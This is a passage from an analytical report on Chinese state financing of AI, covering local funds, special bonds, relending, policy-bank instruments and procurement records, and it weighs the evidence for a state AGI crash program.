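The central government has been trying to stop cities from copying one another. *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), known as Document No. 1, restricted new county-level funds and said that a government should not, in principle, set up two funds for the same industry. It also barred governments from creating funds to attract businesses from elsewhere and encouraged them to reduce or drop reinvestment quotas.

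The ban on duplicate funds applied to each government separately, so a hundred cities could still have one AI fund each. In January 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission addressed this gap more directly in its *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), which requires each province to list the industries its funds should support, based on local strengths, and warns against blindly following trends. Similar funds that overlap in one area must adjust and eventually close, or they can merge.

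A scoring system backs up these measures. *新规破解科创投资痛点* (张, 2026), an analysis for the credit-rating company Lianhe, explains that a local fund earns full marks on one test if at least 90 percent of its money goes to industries on the provincial list. On another, it earns nothing if its reinvestment quota exceeds 1.5 times. It also loses marks for making a company move its registered address. Hangzhou's deal with 01.AI came nine months later and included a new headquarters, which suggests the old practices continue, although the scoring may not cover the investors involved.

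In June 2026 the State Council went further with Document No. 54. According to 王 (2026), in *从扩规模到提质量*, in principle counties may not create new funds. Provincial governments and a few cities with independent planning status must coordinate the funds in their areas and generally prevent new ones where a similar fund already exists. The State Council also promises rules on contracts that oblige companies to meet performance targets or compensate investors. 王 expects the document to stop almost all new county-level funds for the next year or two. Shenyang, a provincial capital, still launched its AI fund that September.

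These rules are modest evidence against a local role in an AGI crash program. Beijing is telling provinces to pursue different industries and avoid waste, without directing them to support one laboratory. The provincial lists might still not spread the money out, since every province can put AI on its list. The January measures also let the party leadership and the State Council set different rules for particular funds, so a special program would not have to follow the usual rules.

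### Why local herding looks like a national plan

When Beijing names a priority, local leaders have good reason to follow it, whether or not their area suits the industry. Setting up an AI fund shows loyalty to national policy and might attract companies. Luong cites a Chinese research firm that found many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies.

Many separate local funds can be mistaken for a single large program. Suppose 50 cities each create a 1-billion-yuan AI fund, and each fund divides its money equally among 20 local companies. Together the funds hold 50 billion yuan, nearly as much as the National AI Fund. But the money is spread across 1,000 companies, which gives a Herfindahl index of 0.001, and no official has authority over the whole sum.

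The industry ministry issued national guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, and provinces and cities soon produced their own plans and funds. By Wang's figures, Chinese companies working on AI for robots and other machines raised about 50 billion yuan across 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, an average of about 82 million yuan a round. More than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid-robot market within two years.

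Herding can also concentrate money on one company. Investment funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have bought into Unitree, a robot maker based in Hangzhou, as have Tencent and Alibaba. Wang attributes this kind of concentration to investors looking for safe investments and following government signals. Several local funds backing the same company therefore does not necessarily mean that the central government ordered them to.

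The terms of the investments would help to show whether cities were following a central instruction or pursuing their own interests. Local officials normally want an office, a factory or tax income in return for their money. If many cities, including poor ones, paid for the same distant laboratory and asked for none of these, a central instruction would be the most likely explanation.

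## Local financing vehicles, special bonds and compute subsidies

Cities also fund AI data centres through special bonds and loans to their financing companies (LGFVs), and most of this spending never appears under science or technology in a budget. They can add support that is even harder to see, such as land sold below the market price, discounted electricity, and vouchers that cover part of local firms' bills for computing time.

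| Form of support | Who bears the cost | Where an outsider might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Company loan | The LGFV, and perhaps the city if it cannot repay | Company accounts and bond prospectuses |
| Special bond | The province and city, until project income repays it | The project's bond plan and the separate budget for government funds |
| Cheap land | The city, which collects less for the plot | Land sale records, compared with nearby sales |
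| Cheap power | The city, the grid company or a power producer | Local electricity price rules |
| Computing vouchers | The department that redeems them | That department's budget, often under a general heading |

Discounts on land and power are the hardest to trace, because they consist of money that someone chose not to collect.

### A computing centre in Xuchang

Xuchang Finance Bureau (2025) published the bond plan for one such centre in Xuchang, a city in the central province of Henan. It is an "edge cloud" centre, which does its computing close to its users. The plan puts the total cost at 610 million yuan, or about $85 million.

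| Source of money | Amount (yuan) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| New special bonds, July to September 2024 | 358 million | 15 years at 2.17 to 2.48 percent |
| Money moved from special bonds of 2018 and 2020 | 26.6 million | 4.06 and 3.70 percent |
| Loan from the Postal Savings Bank | 120 million | 10 years at about 4 percent |
| The owner's money | 105.4 million | |

The owner is a digital-economy company that the city's finance bureau wholly owns through a parent company. According to the plan, it is not a financing platform with hidden debt still to clear, so it qualifies for special bonds. An analyst who searched only official lists of LGFVs could miss it, although it borrows and builds for the city as an LGFV would. The bank loan is in the name of a subsidiary.

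The bonds are generally easier to find. The city's 2024 bond list includes the 358 million yuan but leaves out the 26.6 million, because the province had sold those bonds years earlier and the city later repurposed the money.

The subsidy is much smaller than the sum borrowed. The new bonds carry an average interest rate of about 2.3 percent. If the bank would have charged 4 percent on the same 358 million yuan, the bonds save the centre about 6 million yuan a year at first, and less as it repays them. The land cost 1.86 million yuan, or 0.3 percent of the total. The price may include a discount, or land in Xuchang may be cheap.

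Little of the money pays for AI chips. The equipment list includes 20 servers with AI chips, which cost 11.5 million yuan in total, or 1.9 percent of the project, while the centre's main group of ordinary cloud servers costs 268 million yuan. Each AI server holds eight Nvidia chips, either V100s or T4s, which are designs from 2017 and 2018. The total is 160 chips, while the industry ministry wanted 1,024 in each data centre under its 2023 call for AGI projects. The whole site has 600 racks of 8 kilowatts each, or 4.8 megawatts, while 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts.

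The plan's stated uses are public services, medical imaging, city administration and a cloud for state-owned companies. It names 15 prospective clients, including the surveillance company Hikvision for training large models and iFlytek for running them. Only two clients, a China Mobile subsidiary and a software company from Fujian, had signed letters of intent, and the sample server listed for each has no AI chips.

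The income forecast is much more optimistic than those two letters. It assumes that 100 of the racks will earn 1.9 million yuan each per year from cloud services, with 70 percent in use in the first year, 80 percent in the second and 90 percent for the next twelve. That comes to 2.34 billion yuan over 14 years, nearly four fifths of the centre's expected income. The planners set the price by averaging Alibaba Cloud's charges for eight types of server and taking off about 30 percent. They held it constant for the whole period, although servers lose value quickly as newer ones appear.

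National auditors have repeatedly caught local governments inflating expected income to get bonds approved, though Xuchang's forecast may prove right. Caixin (2026) reports that a 2024 audit of nine provinces found problems with the use of 132.6 billion yuan of special bond money. Earlier audits had found money sitting unused or going to running costs and unrelated debts. If Xuchang's centre earns too little, the finance bureau can repay bondholders by cutting other budget money for the bodies responsible, in which case the loss might appear in the accounts only as a cut to other spending.

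### How the rules widened

Special bonds began in 2015, and their annual quota rose from 1.35 trillion yuan in 2018 to 3.65 trillion in 2021, according to Caixin. *China Retains USD638.3 Billion Special Bond Quota to Fund Local Projects* (Chen, 2026) reports a quota of 4.4 trillion yuan for both 2025 and 2026. That sum also has to cover old hidden debts and overdue payments to companies.

Xuchang's bonds show that computing centres could already qualify in mid-2024. A State Council reform that December made such projects easier to finance. Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024) reported that the government had introduced a list of banned projects, such as official buildings, vanity projects and theme parks. Local governments could propose a wider range of other projects.

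*Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the reform also let special bonds serve as project capital for infrastructure in some emerging industries. Project capital is the owner's stake, which Chinese rules usually set at 20 percent or more of the cost so that a project does not rest wholly on debt. In the Xuchang plan, capital came to 20.55 percent of the cost, but it would have been 17.3 percent without 20 million yuan of bond money. Elsewhere, the same plan states that no bond money counts as capital. Counting borrowed money as capital lets a city start a data centre with less of its own cash, so a new project is weaker evidence that the city sacrificed other spending.

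Some provincial-level governments no longer need Beijing's approval for each special bond project. Caixin's *China Expands Fast-Track Bond Pilot for Local Governments* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the central government added four provincial-level areas, including heavily indebted Chongqing, to a scheme that lets local authorities review their own projects. A bond for a project in one of these areas may therefore be better evidence of the local government's priorities than of Beijing's.

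No official total seems to exist for special bonds that fund AI or digital projects in 2025 or 2026. Yicai's *Chinese Localities Sell Record USD576 Billion of Bonds in First Four Months* cites an expert's view that support for computing centres is growing, but gives no amount. In 2025, Beijing first allowed special bonds to put money into government investment funds. Chen (2025), in *Chinese Localities Issue Nearly USD12 Billion Special Bonds for Gov’t Investment Funds*, counted 82.5 billion yuan of these bonds by that November, but the funds serve technology and industry generally.

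There is no national total yet, so city project lists are the best substitute, though project names can be misleading. Xuchang's 2024 list totals 2.06 billion yuan, of which 17 percent went to an edge cloud centre and 1 percent to the second phase of the Central Plains AI Computing Centre, the only project with AI in its name. Much of the rest went to housing, heating, industrial parks and a care home.

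### Cheap power, vouchers and Chinese chips

A power discount can be worth as much as a low-interest bond. If the racks at Xuchang's centre ran at full load all year, they would use about 42 million kilowatt-hours. An assumed discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would then save the centre about 4.2 million yuan a year.

Vouchers directly help the customer. If a start-up rents computing time for 1 million yuan and has a voucher for 30 percent of the bill, it pays 700,000 yuan and the city pays the centre the other 300,000. If the city also owns the centre, the voucher helps the centre too, by raising its income and making it look busier. Calculating the real subsidy would require the voucher's value, its upper limit, the list of firms that used it and the chips it covered. No national total for vouchers or power discounts seems to be public.

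National policy supports compute subsidies. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the plan backs government purchases of computing services and the leasing of computing power, and aims to lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. Subsidising many small users is a sensible way to spread AI through the economy, but it would be a strange way to supply one laboratory, since the state could give it chips directly.

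China increasingly attaches conditions about chips to state funding. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reports that officials told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. One private project in the north-west stopped before construction because it had planned to use Nvidia chips. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

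The order for data centres to remove foreign chips already installed is good evidence that these officials cared more about chip self-sufficiency than about getting the most computing power at once. A government trying to reach AGI before its rivals would have reason to use every good chip it could get. It might still prefer Chinese chips if it feared that Washington would cut off the foreign supply, but it is hard to see why it would remove chips it already had.

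### Treasury bonds and a 2-trillion-yuan plan

The central government pays for some computing infrastructure with ultra-long treasury bonds. *China Issues Second Batch of Key Projects for 2026* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, allocated 216.8 billion yuan of this money to 336 projects in April 2026. The projects included AI infrastructure, underground pipes, farmland, Yangtze transport and universities, and the announcement gave no separate figure for AI infrastructure. The projects averaged about 645 million yuan each, close to the cost of Xuchang's modest centre.

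A much larger program may follow. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that the state planner and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Treasury bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money, and bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change, and there seems to be no public sign since then that Beijing has approved the plan.

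If Beijing did approve the plan, it would be the largest piece of evidence in the financial record that the state had made AI computing a national priority. Spread evenly, the spending would come to 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, half of what the ultra-long bonds provide for all major projects in 2026. The plan would also shift decisions from cities to the central government. Its annual spending would be less than a tenth of the $725 billion that Bloomberg says American companies are setting aside for AI in 2026, though building costs are lower in China and the plan excludes private firms such as Alibaba.

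The reported purpose fits industrial policy better than a crash program. The planners want to link scattered centres into one network by 2028 and to spread AI in health care, transport and city management. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects the economy as a whole to be the main beneficiary.

### Where the $100 billion figure comes from

Many accounts of Chinese AI repeat that the state has put $100 billion into AI data centres since 2021. The figure comes from one sentence in the Reuters report on foreign chips. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data centre projects had "drawn more than US$100 billion in state funding". It did not list the projects, give yearly totals or explain what it counted as state funding.

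Reuters reported far less state investment in computing centres in an earlier review of procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025) in July 2025. It counted 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in part of 2025, for a total of 39.5 billion yuan, or about $5.5 billion. The later figure is about 18 times as large.

The different dates cannot explain much of the gap. The data centre boom began in 2022, so 2021, 2022 and a few months of 2025 are very unlikely to account for the other $95 billion when the total for 2023 was only 2.4 billion yuan. The two reviews must have counted different things. The larger one may include the full cost of any project that received some state money, including the private and borrowed share, or the planned value of projects that never went ahead. Reuters notes that most Chinese data centres have had some state help, so counting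 full project costs would cover most of the industry.

Depending on the method, the Xuchang centre could count toward a total as 610 million yuan for the whole project, 385 million for the special bonds, or 11.5 million for the servers with AI chips. The yearly saving from the cheap bonds is smaller than any of these. The $100 billion is therefore best read as a rough value for projects with state involvement, not as a subsidy figure, let alone as spending on AGI.

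### What the debt clean-up means for future spending

For years local governments borrowed outside their official limits, largely through local government financing vehicles (LGFVs), building up what China calls hidden debt. In November 2024 Beijing arranged for them to replace 10 trillion yuan of it with official bonds over several years. S&P's Chinese ratings company (2024), in *“十万亿”化债，释放了什么信号*, calculates that the hidden debt they must clear by 2028 falls from 14.3 trillion yuan to 2.3 trillion, because of this swap and because another 2 trillion can be repaid on its original schedule. The average amount they must clear each year falls from 2.86 trillion yuan to 460 billion.

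Cities that swap hidden debt for special bonds get more time to repay, but they still owe the money. These swaps also make bond totals misleading, because a city can issue far more special bonds without building anything new. Xuchang Finance Bureau (2024) reported that the province raised the city's special-debt quota by 11.24 billion yuan in 2024. Xuchang used 7.14 billion to replace hidden debt and 4.1 billion to finish existing projects. Nationally, about half of the local bonds sold by late February 2026 refinanced old ones, according to Yicai's *China’s 2026 Local Gov’t Bond Issuance Hits USD332 Billion* (2026).

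Cities will probably have less freedom to build speculative data centres. S&P's Chinese analysts (2024), in *发展与化债并举*, expected LGFVs to face closer supervision and continued difficulty raising money, while land sales were weak and interest costs were rising. 罗, 方 and 牛 (2025), in *化债成绩、挑战及建议*, add that many LGFVs are struggling to become ordinary companies and that local governments still owe businesses money. More LGFVs are also leaving the official lists, so later searches for "LGFV" projects may find fewer even if the same companies keep building.

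Beijing has also restricted local computing projects. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, the state planner barred local governments from small computing projects in 2025 and set conditions for others, such as a signed agreement to buy the computing power. Over 100 projects had been cancelled in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023, and sources estimated that centres were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

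Pressure from local debt could make future spending records more informative about Beijing's priorities. A city gives up little by building a data centre when credit is easy. If Beijing protected AI computing while indebted cities cut spending on roads, housing and wages, that choice would show a much stronger priority.

### Many local centres and a few large ones

Bond plans and tenders usually show a computing centre's location, planned size and start date, and stated purpose, but seldom who uses it. A tender from Shenzhen's Longgang district covers AI servers, ordinary servers, network switches and three years of maintenance. The stated justification is the city's AI plan and the needs of "potential" clients, none of whom are named. The tender can't show whether a laboratory later rented all the servers to train a model or nobody rented them.

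Records up to 2025 suggest that there were many local computing sites. An official at a state think tank said that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, explains that local governments raced to build them to meet digital targets, often without checking demand or power supply. Even the capital has only a small share of national computing capacity. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) puts Beijing's AI computing capacity at 82,000 petaflops in mid-2026, about 4 percent of the national figure for March in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (China Daily, 2026).

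Linking these sites will not soon let them work as a single computer. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory told China Daily that a live database now covers about 70 percent of the country's computing resources. Over the next five years the network should begin to share tasks among selected participants, but moving work freely between providers could take one or two decades. Training a frontier model also needs very fast connections between chips, which are hard to provide across scattered centres that use different types of chip.

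Some newer evidence points to larger sites. Most of the state investment that Reuters counted for early 2025 was in the western region of Xinjiang. The current five-year plan calls for exploring "ultra-large" AI computing clusters and, in Triolo's reading, AGI. In July 2026 the state-backed server maker Sugon announced a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips, over 600 times as many as in Xuchang's plan. That is enough for serious frontier training if the chips perform well. China Daily's account does not name the cluster's users. If one laboratory has most of the cluster for months at a time, that would be stronger evidence of an AGI effort than thousands of local bond plans.

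## State bank lending and central bank relending

Xinhua reported that Chinese banks had 283 trillion yuan of loans outstanding at the end of September 2026. Moving 0.1 percent of that to AI would supply 283 billion yuan, nearly five times the capital of the National AI Fund. Banks can therefore report very large totals for technology lending, but the subsidy in those loans is usually only a small cut in the interest.

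### How relending works

The central bank's main tool for this purpose is a relending facility for technological innovation and equipment upgrades. Officials first draw up lists of companies and projects that qualify. According to a guide that Chongqing's city government issued in March 2026, an upgrade project must cost at least 2 million yuan, already be under construction, and include new equipment or technical improvements, not just buildings. A commercial bank then chooses a borrower from the lists and makes the loan.

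After lending to a company, a commercial bank can borrow from the People's Bank of China, the central bank, at 1.25 percent for one year, and can extend this twice by a year each time. It could refinance 60 percent of the loan this way until September 2026, when the central bank raised the share to 100 percent, according to Xinhua. The company still owes the commercial bank, which in turn owes the central bank. In its second-quarter monetary policy report, the People's Bank of China (2026) describes a related facility for private companies and says that commercial banks make their own lending decisions and bear the risk.

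Suppose a factory borrows 100 million yuan for new machines and its bank refinances the whole loan through central bank relending at 1.25 percent. Relending can last three years, so new three-year deposits are a fair comparison. Banks paid an average of 1.63 percent on those deposits in June 2026, so relending saves the bank 0.38 percentage points, or 380,000 yuan a year. Compared with the 1.28 percent that banks paid on new time deposits of all lengths, the saving is only 30,000 yuan a year. New one-year deposits, at 1.20 percent, were cheaper than relending, although banks also spend money to attract depositors.

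The factory gains only if the bank passes on some of the saving. The average rate on loans under the facility was about 2.7 percent, according to a central bank official in 金融界's *央行货币政策司司长谢光启：截至4月末银行发放科技创新和技术改造贷款1.5万亿元* (2026). Company loans in general cost 3.04 percent in June, so a typical borrower under the facility might pay 340,000 yuan less a year on a 100 million yuan loan. Adding this to the bank's 380,000 yuan would probably count much of the same money twice. Some of the discount may also be unrelated to policy, if the companies on the lists are safer borrowers than average.

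The Ministry of Finance provides a larger subsidy than the central bank. It pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest on equipment-upgrade loans, according to Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). This would save the factory 1.5 million yuan a year on a loan of 100 million yuan. The combined subsidy from the ministry and the central bank is still less than 2 percent of the loan each year.

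The facility's quota is now 1.4 trillion yuan. If banks used all of it and saved 0.38 percentage points in interest, the relending subsidy would be about 5.3 billion yuan a year. Counting the full quota as a subsidy would overstate that amount by a factor of more than 250.

### What the facility has financed

Jiemian describes the quota as rising from 500 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, but 300 billion of the increase came in 2025, according to the central bank's report for the end of that year. The other 400 billion came in early 2026, when the central bank also opened the facility to small and medium-sized private companies with high research spending. The last 200 billion came in September.

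The September change reduced the amount of lending that a full quota can support, even though the quota grew. When the central bank refinanced 60 percent of each loan, a quota of 1.2 trillion yuan could support 2 trillion yuan of loans, but at 100 percent, a quota of 1.4 trillion supports only 1.4 trillion. The change made each loan more attractive to the bank that grants it, which suggests that finding willing lenders and suitable borrowers had become a bigger problem than the size of the quota.

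By the end of April 2026, banks had lent 1.5 trillion yuan under the facility. Only 218.8 billion yuan, about 15 percent, was for technological innovation. About 1.3 trillion went to equipment upgrades in 8,250 projects, or roughly 160 million yuan per project. Jiemian lists AI among 14 eligible sectors, alongside greenhouse farming and shopping facilities. Caixin's *China Expands Loan Support for Tech Innovations and Equipment Upgrades* (2026) reported the recent extension to AI on 1 May, so the April total probably includes few loans that depended on it.

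Local announcements can make the lending look larger than it is. 东方财富网's *上海：截至一季度末科技创新和技术改造贷款签约金额1490亿元* (2026) reports that Shanghai's banks had signed 149 billion yuan of these loans by the end of March 2026, but that borrowers owed only 67.6 billion. Companies may have repaid part of the difference, but probably had yet to draw much of it.

### Why "technology loans" are a poor measure

The central bank reported that technology loans grew by 12.0 percent in the year to September 2026, while yuan loans as a whole grew by 4.8 percent. This is good evidence that banks are shifting towards technology, but growth rates are a weak guide to priority. For example, loans to the elder-care industry grew by 16.2 percent over the same year, from a very small base.

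A sector's share of new lending can also mislead, because it depends on what happens to every other kind of loan. GMT8 Press' *Central Bank* (2026), a translation of official statements, puts technology's share of the increase in all loans at 28.6 percent in 2025. Suppose banks add 3 trillion yuan of technology loans and 9 trillion of other loans, which makes technology's share 25 percent. If homeowners and developers then pay off 3 trillion yuan more than they borrow, total lending rises by only 9 trillion, and the same 3 trillion yuan of technology loans becomes 33 percent of the increase. Something like this has been happening in China, where property loans fell by 5.2 percent in the year to September 2026.

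The categories are also broad, and some describe the borrower instead of the purpose of the loan. Loans to small technology companies grew by 20.1 percent and loans to "high-tech enterprises" by 17.2 percent, but a battery maker with the right certificate could raise either total by borrowing to build a warehouse. About 307,000 small technology companies had bank loans in September 2026. Dividing the 3.6 trillion yuan that such companies owed at the end of 2025 by that number gives an average of about 12 million yuan, less than the price of one of the eight-chip Nvidia servers that DeepSeek was pricing this year.

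The set of companies counted as technology companies can also change. China Banking News put these loans at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. Growth of 19.8 percent, the official rate for 2025, would have taken them to 3.9 trillion, not 3.6 trillion. Officials probably calculated the growth rate for a revised list of companies, or revised the earlier total. Either way, an analyst can't subtract one year's figure from the next to measure new lending.

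Banks also have a reason to relabel loans. Regulators have pressed them to lend more to small technology companies, and a bank can raise its reported total without making new loans by identifying existing customers that already qualify. The published growth rates don't show how common this is. The number of companies getting their first bank loan is a better sign of new lending. The relending facility had reached 21,000 of these companies by April 2026, which is an achievement for small-business finance but has little to do with frontier AI.

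Even the subsidies for small companies extend well beyond technology. A 2026 notice from China's Ministry of Finance offers private companies a subsidy covering 1.5 percentage points of interest for up to two years, on loans of up to 50 million yuan per borrower. One company can therefore receive at most 1.5 million yuan. The eligible industries include cars, medicines, aircraft, servers, logistics, farming and fishing, and AI appears at the end as an example of an emerging field.

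### Policy banks and the 800 billion yuan

Policy banks have more freedom to make large, risky investments because they exist to serve government goals. In 2025 the government gave them a new way to do so, called "new policy-based financial instruments", which they use to supply project capital, the owner's stake in a project. They placed 500 billion yuan in 2025 and 800 billion in 2026. The 2026 money is separate from the 800 billion yuan of ultra-long treasury bonds that the central government planned for that year.

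The central bank helps fund the instruments through pledged supplementary lending (PSL), its loans to policy banks. In September 2026 it cut the PSL rate from 1.75 to 1.5 percent and let the policy banks use PSL for six kinds of network, including computing, water pipes and logistics. The subsidy may be tiny, since Yicai pointed out shortly before the cut that PSL cost more than the policy banks' own bonds.

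张 and 刘 (2026), in *2026年8000亿元新型政策性金融工具完成投放*, give the amounts for each bank. AI appears only inside wider groups.

| Bank | Total placed (yuan) | Group that includes AI | Amount for that group (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Development Bank | 365 billion | AI, digital economy, green projects, biomedicine, consumption | 179 billion |
| Export-Import Bank | 120 billion | Digital economy, AI and other emerging industries | just under 60 billion |
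| Agricultural Development Bank | 315 billion | AI, digital economy, drones and other low-altitude aviation, consumption, green projects | nearly 200 billion |

The three groups add up to about 440 billion yuan, or 55 percent of the total. This is an upper limit on AI's share, and the true figure could be far lower, because the groups also include wind farms and shopping centres.

A few individual projects are more informative. *8000亿新型政策性金融工具已投放，三家银行支持方向差异化互补* (杜, 2026) reports that China Development Bank, which also helped to finance the Big Fund, put 780 million yuan into three computing centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. This is only 0.2 percent of what the bank placed, though it may have supported other centres too. But the bank's money covers an average of 6.6 percent of the cost of the projects it supports. If that share applied in Ulanqab, the three centres would cost about 12 billion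 yuan, roughly 20 times as much as the one in Xuchang.

The Export-Import Bank put much more into chips, including 9 billion yuan for a single chip production base in Guangdong. That was 7.5 percent of the money it placed across hundreds of projects. The Agricultural Development Bank instead spread its money across nearly 2,000 projects, averaging about 100 million yuan each, and 45 percent of its clients are at county level.

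The banks placed all 800 billion yuan between September and 28 October 2026. Economic conditions explain this speed more simply than an urgent technology program would. 财新's *8000亿元新型政策性金融工具投放完成 聚焦数字经济和人工智能等* (2026) cites analysts at a credit-rating company who found that public spending and special bond sales had been slow that year, so Beijing had a reason to get money into construction before winter whatever the projects were for. 张 and 刘 also report that the instruments went mainly to 11 provinces with large economies, as one would expect of a stimulus.

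The totals above exclude the ordinary loans that the policy banks plan to make to the same projects. The 11.5 trillion yuan of investment that the instruments are said to support, however, is the full cost of the projects, including money from other sources.

### Bank of China's trillion yuan

In January 2025 Bank of China, a large state-controlled commercial bank, announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. According to ChinaTalk, the launch carried unusual political weight. The heads of China Mobile, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the model developer Zhipu took part, and several central ministries sent representatives. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres in China's eight designated AI hubs as a priority.

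Besides large models, the plan covers chips, data and algorithms, and the use of AI in robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk's Skeptic thought the plan was as dispersed as the earlier AI megaproject.

The trillion yuan figure also combines shares, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, which don't add up to a meaningful total. A company that borrows 100 million yuan from the bank can spend it but must later repay it. When an insurer covers a data centre worth 100 million yuan, the owner receives nothing unless something goes wrong. If the bank's leasing company buys servers and rents them out, the user gets the servers but the bank keeps them as security. The figure may count the loan, the insurance cover and the leased servers at full value.

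Spread evenly, the Bank of China plan comes to 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) a year. ChinaTalk compares this with the $100 billion a year that Stargate, the American data-centre project, intended to spend, but one figure is bank financing and the other is construction spending. A comparison with other Chinese lending is more useful. Loans to companies and public institutions grew by 11.1 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026. Six months of the plan would be less than 1 percent of that, so the bank could meet its target largely with loans it would have made anyway.

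The launch figure doesn't show how much the bank has paid out, and ChinaTalk's account dates from early 2025, too soon for any results. An analyst who finds a later figure from the bank would need to check whether it covers only new loans since the launch or everything that AI-related customers owe, and whether it counts money drawn or credit on offer. As with the Shanghai loans, these amounts could differ by half or more.

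### How far bankers' caution matters

ChinaTalk's Skeptic argues that state banks would never bet heavily on AGI because they prefer safe, mature technologies. The arithmetic of lending supports this. A bank that lends at 2.7 percent and borrows at 1.25 percent breaks even when

(1 − p) × 1.027 = 1.0125

where p is the share of loans that it loses completely within a year. This gives p = 1.4 percent, before staff and other costs. If the bank had to pay 1.63 percent for its money, p would be 1.0 percent. Cheap relending therefore lets it tolerate about four more failures per thousand borrowers. An AI laboratory with a 10 percent chance of failing in a year would have to pay 12.5 percent interest for the bank to break even.

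Shares suit such companies better because an investor who loses everything on several of them can recover the money from one success. Chinese banks have begun to buy shares through asset investment companies (AICs), subsidiaries that the largest banks first set up to swap troubled companies' debts for shares. One example is the Bank of Communications' Shenzhen fund. 姚 reports that it will run for ten years, a long time for a bank to wait. But the fund is small and belongs to a high-tech zone in one district, so it looks more like local venture capital than a bet on AGI.

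The Guangdong chip base shows the limits of the argument from caution. Project capital normally absorbs losses before loans do. If a factory is funded with 2 billion yuan of capital and 8 billion of loans, its value can fall by a fifth before the lenders lose anything. A policy bank that supplies the capital can therefore make a risky project safe enough for cautious commercial banks. The central bank has also created a 200-billion-yuan tool for sharing the risk on technology bonds, which addresses bankers' fear of losses more directly than cheap relending does.

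The Chinese state could use the same methods for AGI. It could put capital into a very large computing cluster, let banks lend against the building and the chips, and rent everything to one laboratory. Bankers' caution is therefore a good reason to doubt that ordinary technology lending is funding an AGI race, but it is weak evidence that the state could not make banks fund one. So far, the clearest case of a state bank taking a large risk on one project is a chip factory, which fits a push for chip self-sufficiency at least as well as an AGI race.

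## Government, state-enterprise and military procurement

Procurement records are more specific than financing records because a buyer has to describe what it wants before suppliers can bid, whereas a loan or share purchase rarely shows what a company will do with the money. Chinese government offices, state-owned companies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) all publish such descriptions, and researchers have collected thousands of them to find out what the state buys from the AI industry.

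### What a tender notice contains

One purchase can produce several notices, since a buyer may announce a need, invite bids or price quotations, change the terms, and name the winner. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a CSET study of military purchases, treats the early notices as signs of what the armed forces want and the award notices as signs of what they are getting. An award notice normally names the buyer, the winner and the product, and often gives the price.

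Civilian notices appear on national and local government procurement websites. The PLA opened its own site in 2005 to promote "integrity, fairness and openness" in its purchasing (Lewis 2005, *PLA Procurement Website*). The PLA therefore has a reason to publish its purchases, to limit corruption, as well as an obvious reason to hide them.

Procurement notices can be detailed enough to identify police suppliers. Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that the research group C4ADS used tenders and invoices from Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Tibet and Hong Kong to name companies that supply state surveillance.

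### From notices to a dataset

Researchers usually begin by running a program that saves every notice on a website (scraping). They then search the saved text for words linked to AI, discard false matches, remove duplicates and add up the prices.

Keyword searches need a lot of checking. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the titles of 18,354 public contract awards for 14 broad terms and found 523 matches. They removed 180 because "learning" had matched military education and "automatic" had matched ordinary factory tools. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a later CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), used hundreds of keywords and also had a language model judge each notice. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The title keywords include "data", "analysis" and "experiment", so the language model probably did much of the filtering.

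Double counting can inflate the number of suppliers as well as the number of purchases. Counting only award notices avoids counting one purchase at several stages. McFaul and colleagues also credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, which reduced the number of suppliers with at least two contracts from 439 to 338.

Adding up contract prices can overstate spending on large models because one contract can cover many things. A tender for Shanghai's 12345 citizen hotline, for example, combines AI tools for its operators with data analysis, map services and rented computing power.

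### The $1.6 billion estimate for 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices that the PLA and state defence companies published between April and November 2020. They identified 343 AI contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards. Most of the 273 suppliers were private companies founded after 2010, and US sanctions and export controls named only 8 percent of the suppliers, according to CSET's summary.

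The contracts were small. The 205 with a listed price averaged $240,000, and the largest was a $3 million contract for a platform to manage drone data. Yet the study is best known for estimating that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

Fedasiuk and colleagues derived that figure from the PLA's total equipment spending, which they put at roughly $86 billion a year. They assumed that AI's share of this spending matched its share of public contracts. The listed prices of the AI contracts add up to only about $49 million. If the contracts without prices cost the same on average, and purchases continued at the same rate all year, the total for public AI contracts would be about $120 million, a thirteenth of the published estimate.

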